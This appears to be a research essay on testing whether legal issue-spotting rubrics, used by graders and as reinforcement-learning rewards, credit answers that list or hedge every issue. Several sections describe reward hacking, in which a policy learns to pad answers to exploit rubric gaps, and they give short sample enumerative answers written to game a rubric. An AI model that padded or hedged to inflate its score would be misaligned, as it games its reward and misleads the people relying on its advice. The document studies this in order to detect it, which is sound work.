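# Testing whether issue-spotting rubrics reward answers that list everything

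## What is an issue-spotting rubric, and why can listing everything raise the score?

Issue spotting is the skill of reading a set of facts and identifying the legal questions they raise. Law schools test it with invented stories. A student in the United States reads a page or two about events such as contract signings and disputes with employers, then writes an analysis in the IRAC form: state the issue, state the rule, apply the rule to the facts, and conclude. A German student writes an opinion that takes up each question in turn, defines what the law requires and tests the facts against it. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes the exam story as a stand-in for the file that a lawyer or a court will later receive.

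In practice, lawyers find the issues in a client's account or the parties' pleadings, and there are usually few of them. In *LexIssue*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had legal experts mark the issues in dispute in 430 Chinese civil cases. The experts found 1,303, or about three per case, and no case had more than seven. A lawyer who advises before a dispute begins must consider a wider range of issues, but she still has to choose among them. If she gives the client twenty questions when only three matter, the client has to work out which three, and is less able to do that than she is.

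### From an expert's expectations to a score

An issue-spotting rubric gives an answer points for identifying the legal issues in a set of facts. It breaks an expert's idea of a good answer into separate criteria, each with its own point value. In the current design, an expert writes the criteria for one particular question, and a grader (a person, but now more often a language model) decides whether the answer meets each one. Nagl finds that legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged on this design since 2025. The evidence supports it, since in the studies he reviews, criteria written for the specific task do more than anything else to bring a model's grades close to those of human graders.

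Two recent benchmarks, both built on Chinese law, show what the criteria look like. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 questions, 473 from legal consultations and 176 in the style of the judicial examination. Legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria, about 19 per question, each worth between −10 and +10 points. In one question, three creditors claim the same car. One holds a registered mortgage, another took the car as a pledge, and the third is a repairer who is keeping it until someone pays his bill. A model's answer put the repairer first, the mortgage second and the pledge third. It earned 26 points: 8 for stating that the repairer's right outranks the earlier security interests, 8 for explaining why the mortgage comes before the pledge, and 10 for giving the full order. It earned nothing on the criteria that required particular articles of the Civil Code.

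*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark, PLawBench, with 850 questions and roughly 12,500 rubric items. Of these questions, 750 ask for the analysis of a case. An answer to one of them typically earns 5 points for a key fact or a correct statute and 10 for a step of reasoning, though sometimes the reasoning points count only if the steps come in the right order. Another 40 questions ask for a court document. In the remaining 60, the model plays a lawyer questioning a client and earns 3 points for asking about a fact that decides the case, 2 for one with substantial influence and 1 for a detail.

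To turn the grader's decisions into a score, suppose a question has *m* criteria. Criterion *j* carries *p<sub>j</sub>* points, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The normalised score that Chen and colleagues use is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(p_j, 0)}$$

The top of the fraction adds the points for every criterion that holds, including any negative points. The bottom adds all the positive points available. An answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no negative one scores 1, and an answer whose negative points outweigh its positive ones scores below zero. Saul-7B-Instruct, for example, a small legal model trained mainly for other legal systems, averaged −0.02 per cent on the hardest consultation questions in LexRubric.

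*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a version of the score in which an answer also gains credit for each negative criterion it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of all weights, ignoring sign. If *P* is the number of positive points on offer and *N* is the total size of the negative ones, this score equals (*P·R* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*). With *P* = 10 and *N* = 5, an empty answer scores 0 on the first formula and 0.33 on the second. The two formulas give the same score when a rubric has no negative criteria. For any one question, the second score is a shifted and compressed copy of the first, so both rank answers in the same order, and an answer that wins by listing under one also wins under the other.

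The same number can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the model being trained, called the policy, write 16 answers to each question. A second language model checked the answers against a rubric of 7 to 20 items written for that question. In one version of the method, the reward was the weighted share of items that the answer satisfied. A training algorithm called GRPO then compared the 16 rewards and adjusted the policy to make answers above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If answers that list more issues keep scoring above the average, the updates will make such answers more probable, even if nobody intends to game the rubric.

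Gunjal and colleagues worked in medicine and science, so their results may not hold in law, though the same procedure can be used there. According to *LexReward* (2026), the reward in training models for legal tasks still depends almost entirely on a final answer that a program can check, such as the predicted charge, the statute or a sum of money. But rubrics are starting to be adopted. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes how to sort PLawBench's criteria into roles so that they can be combined into a reward.

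### Presence and absence criteria

An answer meets a presence criterion by containing something. In one LexRubric consultation, the person seeking advice received repeated money transfers from an admirer, who is now suing to get the money back as a loan. An answer gains 7 points if it cites the relevant judicial interpretation on private lending and explains that transfer records alone do not prove a loan. A disclaimer can also meet a presence criterion. The rubric for the car with three creditors includes a criterion for noting that the analysis rests on the facts given and that the client should check the actual priority against the registration documents.

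An absence criterion checks for errors or unwanted content. In the same loan dispute, an answer loses 8 points if it assumes the parties agreed on a loan and never questions that. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 500 law tasks, has a negative criterion that penalizes irrelevant content instead. It reads "The response discusses IRC Section 355" and applies to a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant.

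The loan criterion penalizes an error in reasoning, and a bare list of issue names will rarely trigger it because a list asserts so little. The tax criterion penalizes irrelevant material, so it matters more for answers that list everything. Such a criterion is hard to write because the expert has to foresee which irrelevant section a model will bring up. The penalty also tends to be small. Akyürek and colleagues advise between −1 and −3 points for minor faults and irrelevant tangents, against +8 to +10 for a critically important element, so one lucky hit on a critical issue outweighs two tangents penalized at the full rate. Some schemes don't penalize irrelevant material at all. The instructions in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* define a penalty item as a legal error or an unsafe statement, which doesn't cover an issue that is real law but has nothing to do with the client.

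An absence criterion can have a positive weight. For example, Gunjal and colleagues phrase their warnings about common mistakes positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and an answer gains points by satisfying them.

Presence criteria also differ in how much they require. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) includes a guide under which the lawyers who annotate answers apply a loose standard, marking an issue as addressed if the answer mentions its title or refers to an argument that a party could make. (A separate column records whether the answer reached the right conclusion on that issue.) Chen and colleagues instead instruct their grader to refuse credit when the wording is too general or when the match takes several steps of inference. The bare words "priority of the repairer's lien" would pass the loose standard but should fail the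 strict one wherever the criterion requires the answer to say who comes first. Nagl would go further and give credit for an argument made or a legal requirement met, rather than for an issue spotted. If legal rubrics generally followed that advice, bare lists would be much less of a problem, though long answers that argue every conceivable point would remain one.

### A founder, an engineer and twenty issues

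In an invented example, the founder of a small company that makes appointment software for dental clinics wants to hire an engineer from a payments firm. His contract has a non-compete clause that bars him from working for the firm's competitors for twelve months after he leaves. She asks whether she may hire him.

The expert's rubric lists eight issues and has no penalties. An answer earns one point for each issue it identifies.

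| Issue in the rubric | Focused answer | List of twenty issues |
|---|---|---|
| Which jurisdiction's law governs the clause | yes | yes |
| Whether that law enforces a clause of this length and reach | yes | yes |
| Whether her company competes with the payments firm at all | yes | no |
| Whether the payments firm could sue her company for inducing a breach | yes | yes |
| Trade secrets and confidential files | no | yes |
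| A ban on soliciting former colleagues or customers | no | yes |
| The risk of a court order that stops him from starting | no | yes |
| Whether he received anything in return for his promise | no | yes |
| **Score** | **4/8 = 0.50** | **7/8 = 0.875** |

The focused answer tells her that appointment software probably does not compete with payments, unless her product also takes payments from patients, and that she should check how the contract defines a competitor before she makes an offer. It explains which law will decide whether the clause is enforceable and what her company risks if it is. The other answer is a list of twenty headings. Seven match the rubric, and the other thirteen are immigration status, background checks, age discrimination, overtime pay, payroll tax, pension transfers, data protection, share options, antitrust, health insurance, defamation, workplace safety and export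 controls. The list omits the one question that will probably decide her case, because nobody could find it without reading the facts.

Suppose that employment lawyers who see both answers, but not the rubric, choose the focused one. That makes it the expert-preferred answer. The list is an enumerative answer, meaning one written to collect credit by breadth. The task is an inversion because the enumerative answer scores at least as high as the expert-preferred one. A grader error is credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, and there is none here because the list does name those seven issues. The example has a rubric gap, meaning a defect in the answer that no criterion penalises, because thirteen of the twenty headings do not belong and the list loses no points for them.

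With no negative criteria, an extra heading can raise the score but cannot lower it. The bottom of the fraction is a fixed number, *P*, and each new heading either matches a criterion the answer had not yet met, which adds that criterion's points to the top, or adds nothing. If a heading has probability *q* of matching an unmet criterion worth *p* points, its expected gain is *qp*/*P*, which is positive however small *q* is. A writer with no idea which issues matter therefore does best by adding more headings, and so does one who knows exactly which issues matter. If the lawyer who wrote the focused answer pastes the list of twenty underneath her advice, the two together cover all eight criteria and she scores 1.00.

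This assumes that the grader decides each criterion separately and that the added text does not contradict or obscure the earlier text. A grader that reads the whole answer and gives one overall mark can mark the list down. Gunjal and colleagues also tried this approach, using the rubric to guide a single rating from 1 to 10, and overall it did better in their experiments than the weighted sum.

Uneven weights can put the better, focused answer ahead of the list, but the rubric still rewards padding. If the question of whether the two companies compete counts for 5 points instead of 1, the total becomes 12. The focused answer then scores 8/12 (0.67) and the list scores 7/12 (0.58). But pasting the list under the focused answer still raises its score from 0.67 to 1.00.

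With equal weights and no penalties, the score is issue recall, the share of the expected issues that an answer raises. Xie and colleagues instead score models on their 430 cases with F1, which combines recall with issue precision, the share of the raised issues that belong there, so surplus issues lower the score. Nagl would use a model to grade exams only if padding a real answer does not raise its score. A rubric like the founder's necessarily fails that check when the padding consists of issue names.

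Nagl cites evidence that human graders, too, give higher grades to longer law exam answers. But he also cites evidence that law essay graders give more credit for discussing major issues than minor ones, which a rubric with eight equal points cannot do.

### When a long list is the right answer

Sometimes a client needs a broad list. A lawyer who prepares a due-diligence checklist for the purchase of a company should list every kind of contract, licence and pending claim that might cause trouble, because an item that turns out not to apply wastes a few minutes, while a missed one can ruin the deal. Likewise, if an exam question asks for every issue, the answer should cover every issue. German examiners can require this breadth explicitly. Normally, a candidate who defensibly answers an early question in a way that disposes of the case need not discuss the later questions, but she must do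 so if the task asks for an auxiliary opinion.

The law itself sometimes requires a complete list. One PLawBench case asks whether a lawsuit over a mobile phone meets the four conditions for filing under Article 122 of China's Civil Procedure Law. An answer that covers only three of them, however well, is incomplete. By contrast, the first step in a copyright case from the same benchmark is to decide whether an image counts as a protected work, and if it does not, there is no infringement to discuss.

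PLawBench's consultation task goes furthest in asking for a long list. Its prompt tells the model to put at least 25 questions to the client and write nothing else. The rubrics for these 60 cases contain about 550 scoring items, or roughly nine per case. (The appendix gives an average of 8.7; the main text gives 21, which does not fit the total.) So even a very good set of 25 questions will usually include a dozen or more that match no item. It would be a mistake to count this as gaming, because the model is following its instructions. PLawBench does deduct points for some kinds of bad questioning. For example, the model loses 3 points, up to a limit of 6, each time it falls back on vague suspicion instead of asking about a specific gap. But precise questions that lead nowhere mostly go unpenalized, which seems right for an interview.

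Whether a long answer is a fault depends on the question. If the founder had asked what her lawyers should check before she hires any senior employee, immigration status, payroll tax and share options would all belong in the answer, and a rubric that deducted points for them would need fixing.

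## How are deliberately enumerative answers written?

To find out whether a rubric rewards breadth, testers need answers whose only fault is breadth. A long answer is sometimes the right one, and a bad answer can have other faults, such as a mistake about the law. The writer, usually a language model, therefore has to state the law correctly throughout and respond to the client's question, without deciding which issues matter, which conclusion is likely or what the client should do.

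### The three types

For a kitchen-sink answer, the instruction might read: "Discuss every legal issue that could arise from these facts. Give each one about two sentences. Do not rank them or call any of them unimportant." For the founder who wants to hire the payments engineer, part of the result could look like this:

> Your lawyers should identify which law governs the engineer's contract, because courts differ in how they treat non-compete clauses. They should also confirm that he has the right to work, which employers must check. You may owe payroll tax where he lives. Export controls could apply if he works with encryption.

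Each sentence is defensible, but after thirty of them the founder still doesn't know whether she may hire the candidate. Every issue must get equal treatment, because a writer who opens with whether the two companies compete, and gives that question three times the space of the others, has started to give advice.

A scoring rule from a legal benchmark for lay readers shows how this type can do well. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pub-LawBench*, have GPT-4o split a reference answer into key points and check how many of them follow from a model's answer. The coverage score is the share of key points found, so forty extra points cost an answer nothing. (Coverage is only one of the benchmark's measures.)

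The instruction for an answer that hedges on every issue could be: "For each issue, give every conclusion a court might reach. Do not say which is more likely, and do not recommend anything."

> The clause may be enforceable, although a court could find it too broad. Your company may or may not count as a competitor of the payments firm, depending on how one defines competition. Hiring him could be safe, or it could expose you to a claim.

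A hedged answer earns credit when a criterion requires a particular conclusion and the grader finds it among the several the answer gives. Nagl warns graders not to pick out the highest-scoring line of reasoning when an answer contradicts itself. A criterion that only requires the answer to discuss competition is even easier to meet, because a hedged answer does discuss it.

The instruction for an issue list is the simplest: "Name every legal issue these facts could raise. Explain nothing."

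> Governing law. Enforceability of the non-compete. Inducing breach of contract. Trade secrets. Non-solicitation. Immigration status. Payroll tax. Export controls.

How much a bare list can earn depends on how the rubric treats conclusions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* has graders check conclusions separately, so a list can earn credit only for the issues it names. The paper also includes a prompt for a single score from 0 to 10, under which a text that gets about half the issues right receives 3 points if it predicts the wrong final order and 7 if it predicts the right one. Neither a list nor an answer that hedges on everything predicts an order, so neither should reach 7.

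Some tasks require only a list. Zheng and colleagues illustrate issue spotting with a tenant whose heater has been broken for weeks, and the expected output is three legal labels, beginning with constructive eviction. Answering with a list of issues therefore tests a rubric only when the client wanted advice.

### Hedging that belongs in the answer

Suppose two appeal courts in the founder's jurisdiction disagree on whether an employer can enforce a twelve-month clause against an engineer who never dealt with customers. A careful lawyer would tell the founder that the point is open, but that the local court will probably follow the more lenient decision because its facts are closer. The lawyer would add that the founder can lower the risk by keeping the engineer away from payments work for a year. This advice expresses calibrated uncertainty and is better than an answer that claims to be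 sure.

A lawyer can usually reuse an empty hedge word for word in another client's advice. "The clause may or may not be enforceable" fits almost any non-compete. The careful lawyer's advice can't be reused this way because the lawyer identifies the disagreement, leans toward one side and tells this founder what to do in the meantime.

Before anyone writes the hedge-everything answer, lawyers should mark which points in the task are settled, which are open, and which depend on a fact the client hasn't supplied. A good answer hedges the open points, but the hedge-everything answer hedges all of them, so a reviewer can identify the settled points it failed to resolve.

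### What the writer may see

Testers should have each type of answer written twice, once by a writer that sees only the question and the facts, and once by a writer that also sees the rubric.

A question-only writer, who sees the question but not the rubric, represents a cautious junior lawyer or a model that has not yet trained against the rubric. This writer doesn't know which issues earn points, so it can gain extra points only by raising more issues. If its answers already outscore the one experts prefer, a model trained against the rubric has very little to learn, because it only has to write longer lists.

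A rubric-aware writer represents a policy late in training. The policy never reads the criteria, but after thousands of scores it may behave as if it had. This assumption is pessimistic, since real training might never produce such a policy.

Work on general-purpose rubrics already includes instructions for rubric-aware writers. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the writer the task, the criteria and a record of past attempts. The writer must produce a complete answer that passes every criterion but substantially fails the task, then explain the failure. If it can't find a failure it can defend, it must return nothing. This option is worth copying, because a writer that has to deliver something will present a harmless omission as a serious failure. The prompt in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also requires the answer to satisfy every criterion, and it rules out refusals,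 empty answers and obvious trolling. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar step, called negative probing, to generate weak answers that the current rubric may miss.

None of these specify how the answer should fail. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, places it in Asia, and still earns full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. This exposes a gap in the rubric that is unrelated to listing. A legal tester who copied the prompt unchanged would probably collect many such errors and few enumerative answers. That is why the rule requires every statement to be correct law and the answer to fail because of its breadth.

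In an intermediate version, the tester shows the writer its total score after each attempt, but not the criteria, and lets it revise. This comes closest to reinforcement learning, though it takes more rounds. In every version, the tester hides the expert-preferred answer, because a writer that has read it will borrow its analysis.

### How much ordinary models list without being asked

Instructing a model to list everything is a more realistic test if models sometimes do so unprompted. The most direct legal evidence on this comes from *LePREC* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 769 Malaysian court decisions on contract law. GPT-4o extracted the facts of each case and then proposed legal issues. The prompt asked for the "most relevant legal issues" and did not invite a long list. Three annotators with backgrounds in Commonwealth law, led by a solicitor with seven years of practice,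 judged the proposals for part of the collection. They counted an issue as relevant only if it bore directly on the main dispute or the core facts. Of 975 proposed issues, they judged 607 (about 62 per cent) relevant and 368 irrelevant.

Part of the excess comes from how Wang and colleagues generated the proposals. They wanted variety, so they gave GPT-4o the first fact alone, then the first two, and so on, and pooled the results. In one case, the buyers of a home claimed damages for late delivery. The two issues taken from the judgment were the date from which to count the delay and whether the price should reflect a credit note. The first fact concerned a booking fee that the developer took before the contract was signed. From this alone, GPT-4o proposed two issues, both about whether the developer was allowed to take the fee. It raised the fee again after the second fact and after the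 third, so the fee accounts for four of the eight proposals in the pool. Even when given all the facts, it proposed four issues, including one about the fee, although the facts stated that taking it broke the housing regulations.

GPT-4o was also poor at removing irrelevant issues afterwards. Wang and colleagues gave it the annotators' definitions and asked it to label each issue, and it was right 70.9 per cent of the time. But the labelled set also contains 213 reference issues, and if those count as relevant, a filter that kept everything would be right 69.0 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also report recall averaged over the relevant and irrelevant classes, which was 58.1 per cent. Together the two figures imply that GPT-4o kept about 92 per cent of the relevant issues and rejected only about 24 per cent of the irrelevant ones. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected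 fewer than one in five. (The paper presents the 62 per cent as the precision of models acting as filters, but it is exactly 607 divided by 975, which is the share of proposals that the annotators accepted.)

The task is difficult but not hopeless. Wang and colleagues' system has a model answer about 2,500 yes-or-no questions about each issue, then feeds the answers into a simple statistical classifier. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was about 80 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-4o.

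These numbers may not carry over to the founder's situation. Both commercial models date from 2024, and newer ones may filter better. The annotators also judged relevance by what the court had to decide, and the answer sheet showed them the court's issues. In a case about a warehouse fire, they marked as irrelevant whether the insurance policy covered the damage, because the Federal Court was only considering whether to review an earlier decision. A lawyer advising the owner just after the fire would have started with that question. So the 62 per cent figure probably understates the share of issues that would matter to someone seeking advice. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often (their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.66). Still, a model that keeps three-quarters of the irrelevant issues when told to remove them needs little prompting to write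 an answer that lists everything.

### Control answers

If an answer that lists everything outscores the founder's focused advice, the grader may simply be rewarding length, or the rubric may credit issues that anyone could name without reading the facts. Control answers help distinguish between these explanations.

The first control is a padded answer. The writer restates the points of the focused advice until it is as long as the kitchen-sink answer, without raising any new issue. If the padded answer gains as much as the kitchen-sink answer, the extra issues did not cause the gain, and if it gains nothing, length alone did not cause it. Testers should check which criteria changed, because a padded answer can gain legitimately when a restatement spells out a step that the original left too terse for the grader to credit.

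Another control is an issue list written from the practice area alone. The writer knows that the matter concerns a non-compete clause in employment law, but sees neither the founder's question nor her facts. A tester can reuse one such list for every non-compete task in the benchmark. The list of twenty headings in the founder's example, which scored 0.875, could have been written this way. If the practice-area list scores about as well as a list written with the facts in view, the rubric measures familiarity with the field rather than attention to the client. Nagl proposes the opposite test, a copy of the facts with no law in it, which should score close to zero.

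The test also needs a good exhaustive answer, one that deserves a high score. For the founder, it would open with the question of competition, explain the other issues that affect her decision, and end with a short list of matters her lawyers can check later, with a reason why each can wait. A rubric that marks this answer down is penalizing breadth, which can easily happen when a repair adds penalties for irrelevant issues. Tkachenko and colleagues describe a way to produce a candidate answer. They prompt a model for a high-quality answer that satisfies every criterion, then have a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer look for anything missing. In law, a practitioner should still confirm that the result is good advice.

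Lawyers see some value in long lists. Wang and colleagues showed two practitioners 50 of the questions that their system uses to judge relevance. A Chinese litigator found even the questions they would not have thought of to be useful prompts. An Australian law professor called the list a useful catch-all but warned that working through many irrelevant questions makes it hard to concentrate. Two interviews are weak evidence, and both readers were lawyers, who can discard what doesn't apply in a way the founder can't.

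### Padding in measured steps

A single comparison can show whether listing more issues raises the score, but not how many are needed. To test that, testers can write four versions of one sound answer, adding 2, 5, 10 and 20 marginal issues. Each longer version should contain all the additions in the shorter ones, and each added issue should get a sentence of the same length, without applying the issue to the facts.

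Suppose the employment lawyers list 24 issues that they would leave out of a short reply to the founder. Four of these issues are in the rubric: trade secrets, soliciting former colleagues or customers, the risk of a court order, and whether the engineer received anything for his promise. The focused answer already earns four of the rubric's eight points. If the tester picks additions from the list at random, an average of one in six will match a criterion.

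| Marginal issues added | Expected new matches | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 0.92 |

The results could differ quite a bit from one random order to another, so the tester should repeat the series with several orders and average the results. Each step also needs a control answer of the same length, padded with text that adds no new issues. The gap between the two curves is the part of the gain that comes from the issues. A flat curve means that the rubric neither credits nor penalizes marginal issues, and only a falling curve shows that some penalty works.

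Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) used a similar design to test software that marks school essays, in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*. They altered student essays and compared the scores before and after. The changes altered the length by 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent and were made at the start, middle or end. Some of the additions were sentences repeated from the essay itself, which resembles the padded control. Others were Wikipedia sentences (on the essay's topic or a different one), song lyrics and false statements.

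The five scoring systems largely failed to detect the alterations. Changing as much as a quarter of an essay with unrelated material did not lower its score, and unrelated material raised scores on average. Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to score original and altered versions, and the human scores for the altered essays were always lower, typically by 3 or 4 points on a ten-point scale. However, the raters knew the original's score, which probably made the alterations easier to spot and penalize.

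The design carries over to law, but the size of the effect does not. Those essay scorers learned to predict a mark from features of the text and had no list of criteria to check, so any inflation came from the grader. With an issue-spotting rubric, inflation can come from the criteria even if the grader makes no mistakes. Nagl found no use of such trained scorers on law exams. The additions in the legal series are also far larger. If the founder's focused answer is 300 words long, twenty extra sentences of 20 words each would more than double it, whereas Kabra and colleagues added at most a quarter of the original length.

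### Checks before scoring

Before any grader sees the enumerative answers, practising lawyers should confirm that they really are worse than the focused one. If they aren't, a high score is no fault in the rubric. The lawyers must not see the criteria or the scores, because someone who knows that an answer covers seven of eight criteria will find it hard to call it poor. (How experts should compare answers, and how far they agree, is a separate problem.)

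Yang and colleagues' procedure is a useful model for this check. Their quality judge receives the task, the answer and a description of the supposed failure, but no criteria or scores. It decides whether the failure is present and, separately, whether it substantially harms the task. For the founder, the description might be "The answer names many issues but never tells her whether she may hire the engineer." A lawyer can verify in a minute whether that failure is present, but deciding whether it does substantial harm takes judgement. Separating the two questions keeps a reviewer from condemning an answer just because it is long.

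Two features of the procedure need changing. First, the judge and the writer run on the same language model and may miss the same problems, which is a reason to use lawyers instead. Second, the judge examines only answers that have already earned full marks. This works for finding weaknesses, but an estimate of how often enumerative answers win must also include those that lost. *PReMISE* (2026) has the same limitation. Its verifier compares an answer with a good reference answer to decide whether it is gaming the rubric, but only if the answer has scored at least 7 out of 10.

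The lawyers must also look for correct analysis that got in by accident, because capable models have difficulty writing badly on purpose. A model told to treat thirty issues alike may still point out that appointment software and payments are different businesses, so the clause may not apply at all. That is most of what the founder needs. If the sentence stays in, the kitchen-sink answer contains the focused one and deserves part of its score. The reviewer should mark every sentence that applies the law usefully to the founder's facts, and the tester should then delete those sentences or discard the answer. Accidental errors also interfere with the test. If lawyers reject an answer because it misstates trade secret law, their verdict has nothing to do with breadth, and the writer has to correct the error before the answer goes back for review.

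Finally, the tester should write down, before scoring, how each answer's score ought to change, if at all. Nagl recommends this for all variants of a real answer. For example, removing a decisive reason must lower the score, and a paraphrase that keeps the legal content must leave it unchanged. Without such a record, a tester who sees a kitchen-sink answer score 0.9 can too easily decide that it was thorough after all. The tester should also record how many answers the lawyers threw out, and why. If the lawyers find most of the kitchen-sink answers to a question helpful, the question probably called for a broad answer and doesn't belong in the test.

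## Which answers do experts prefer, and how reliably can that be known?

The founder's example assumed that employment lawyers would choose the focused advice over the list of twenty issues. If they wouldn't, there is no inversion, and the list may deserve its 0.875. Judges' and lawyers' writing on good practice supports the assumption. The experimental evidence is more limited, and it includes the finding that lawyers comparing two answers tend to pick the longer one, which makes it harder to use expert preference as the standard. All of this evidence comes from law, but much of it concerns court briefs and student exams, which differ from advice to a client.

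### Selection as a professional standard

In the late 1970s a court-appointed lawyer, Michael Melinger, handled the appeal of David Barnes, whom a New York jury had convicted of robbery and assault. Barnes asked him to raise several claims. Melinger rejected most of them, sent Barnes a list of seven points he was considering, and argued three in his brief. The appeal failed. Barnes eventually persuaded a federal appeals court that an appointed lawyer must argue every nonfrivolous point the client asks for, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Jones v. Barnes* (1983).

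Chief Justice Burger, writing for six justices, pointed to the long-standing advice of experienced advocates: they stress "winnowing out weaker arguments on appeal" and concentrate on one central issue, or a few at most. He quoted Justice Jackson's remark from 1951 that legal contentions lose value through over-issue, as a currency does, because a judge who hears many alleged errors starts to doubt each of them. He also quoted a treatise on appeals according to which most cases present one, two or three significant questions. (Xie and colleagues' experts found about three per case in Chinese civil disputes.)

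The Court held only that the Constitution doesn't oblige a lawyer to raise everything. The passage on winnowing rests on practitioners' experience, and part of the reasoning depends on page limits and fifteen-minute oral arguments, which don't constrain an email to a founder. A brief is also written for a court rather than a client. Melinger gave the court three points but gave his client seven to think about, and nobody faulted him for the longer list. Justice Blackmun, who agreed only with the outcome, thought that a lawyer should give the client his best opinion and then argue whatever nonfrivolous claims the client still insists on. Even on that view, the lawyer has to say which course is most likely to succeed, which an answer that simply lists everything doesn't do.

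Law teachers seem to reward selection too. In *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) studied essays by 79 students at 16 US law schools who answered the same contracts question. Essays tended to get higher grades if they focused on major rather than minor issues, and if they argued both sides of an issue while still taking a strong line. An answer that hedges everything argues both sides but doesn't take a strong line. But this is a correlation within one set of essays, and students who select well may also write better in other ways. Nagl cites the same study for a link between higher grades and legal jargon, so some of what graders reward has little merit.

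### Fifty-one lawyers and two ways of judging

The best data on what practising lawyers prefer come from *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), a project of Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal software company Harvey. It uses 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, Harvey's private collection of 100 tasks modelled on the work of large US law firms. Sixteen concern transactions and fourteen concern litigation. One asks for a more client-friendly indemnification clause, and another asks for questions to put to a new client who is being sued. Each task has a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, written by one set of legal experts and reviewed by another. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for faults such as invented or irrelevant content.

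Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote all the answers. Each prompt asked for an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" answer and applied that level to six qualities, which were analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment (defined as willingness to commit to a conclusion) and nuance. The researchers generated 50 answers per task at each level. A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years in practice considered the differences between levels realistic for the work of junior lawyers. The differences are fairly subtle. When asked to pick the better of two answers, GPT-5.4 chose excellent over good 69 per cent of the time and good over intermediate 67 per cent of the time. Other ways of varying quality gave up to 90 per cent agreement, but the researchers wanted non-trivial comparisons.

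Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs with no ties allowed, but not both. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

In single pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9 per cent of the time. The higher-level answer had the higher rubric score 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers also pooled the judgments within each task and calculated the rank correlation between the resulting order and the intended one. With three levels, this correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbours have swapped places, and negative if the order is further off. The average over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores.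 Pairwise judgments took a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 for rubric judgments.

A lawyer disagreed with the intended order about one time in three, so 0.908 does not mean that a lawyer nearly always recognises the better answer. The disagreement was hidden by pooling the votes, about 17 for each comparison of two levels within a task. If each vote independently has a 66.9 per cent chance of going to the higher level, a majority of 17 will go that way about 93 per cent of the time.

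### What happened to the rubric scores

A rubric that measures quality should give better answers more points, but these rubrics mostly didn't. The researchers took each criterion that awards positive points and compared the scores of answers from different quality levels. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1 per cent of comparisons and lower in 10.5 per cent. Some of this small difference is noise, because different lawyers usually gave the two scores.

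Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 of those criteria matched one of the six qualities the researchers varied, mostly completeness. A rubric that mostly checks completeness is close to an issue-spotting rubric and does little to test whether an answer commits to a conclusion.

Deductions mattered much more for the model grader than for the lawyers. The table gives the share of the 30 tasks in which the higher level did better.

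| Comparison | Lawyers, pairwise | Lawyers, rubric | Lawyers, rubric without deductions | GPT-5.4, rubric | GPT-5.4, rubric without deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 93% | 60% | 63% | 50% | 73% |
| Excellent above good | 83% | 53% | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% | 63% | 37% | 83% |

For the lawyers, removing the deductions made little difference. For GPT-5.4, it made a substantial one. GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, but it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The net scores were therefore 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which is almost flat. Better answers were also longer, and GPT-5.4 had to count every occurrence of a fault, so a longer answer gave it more to deduct for. The researchers don't establish how many of those deductions were correct. (Whether penalties can repair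 a rubric that rewards listing is a question for later.)

The researchers also tried seven other model graders, and for all eight, pairwise choices recovered the intended order better than rubric scores did. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer in 89.0 per cent of pairs, but its rubric scores put that answer ahead only 46.5 per cent of the time. The figures were 82.0 and 53.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 59.9 and 42.7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Some models therefore matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. That doesn't make them better judges of legal work, because a grader could match the order in a much simpler way.

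### Length

The longer answer was also the higher-level one in 99.3 per cent of the lawyers' comparisons. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would have identified the higher-level one more often than any lawyer or model in the study did.

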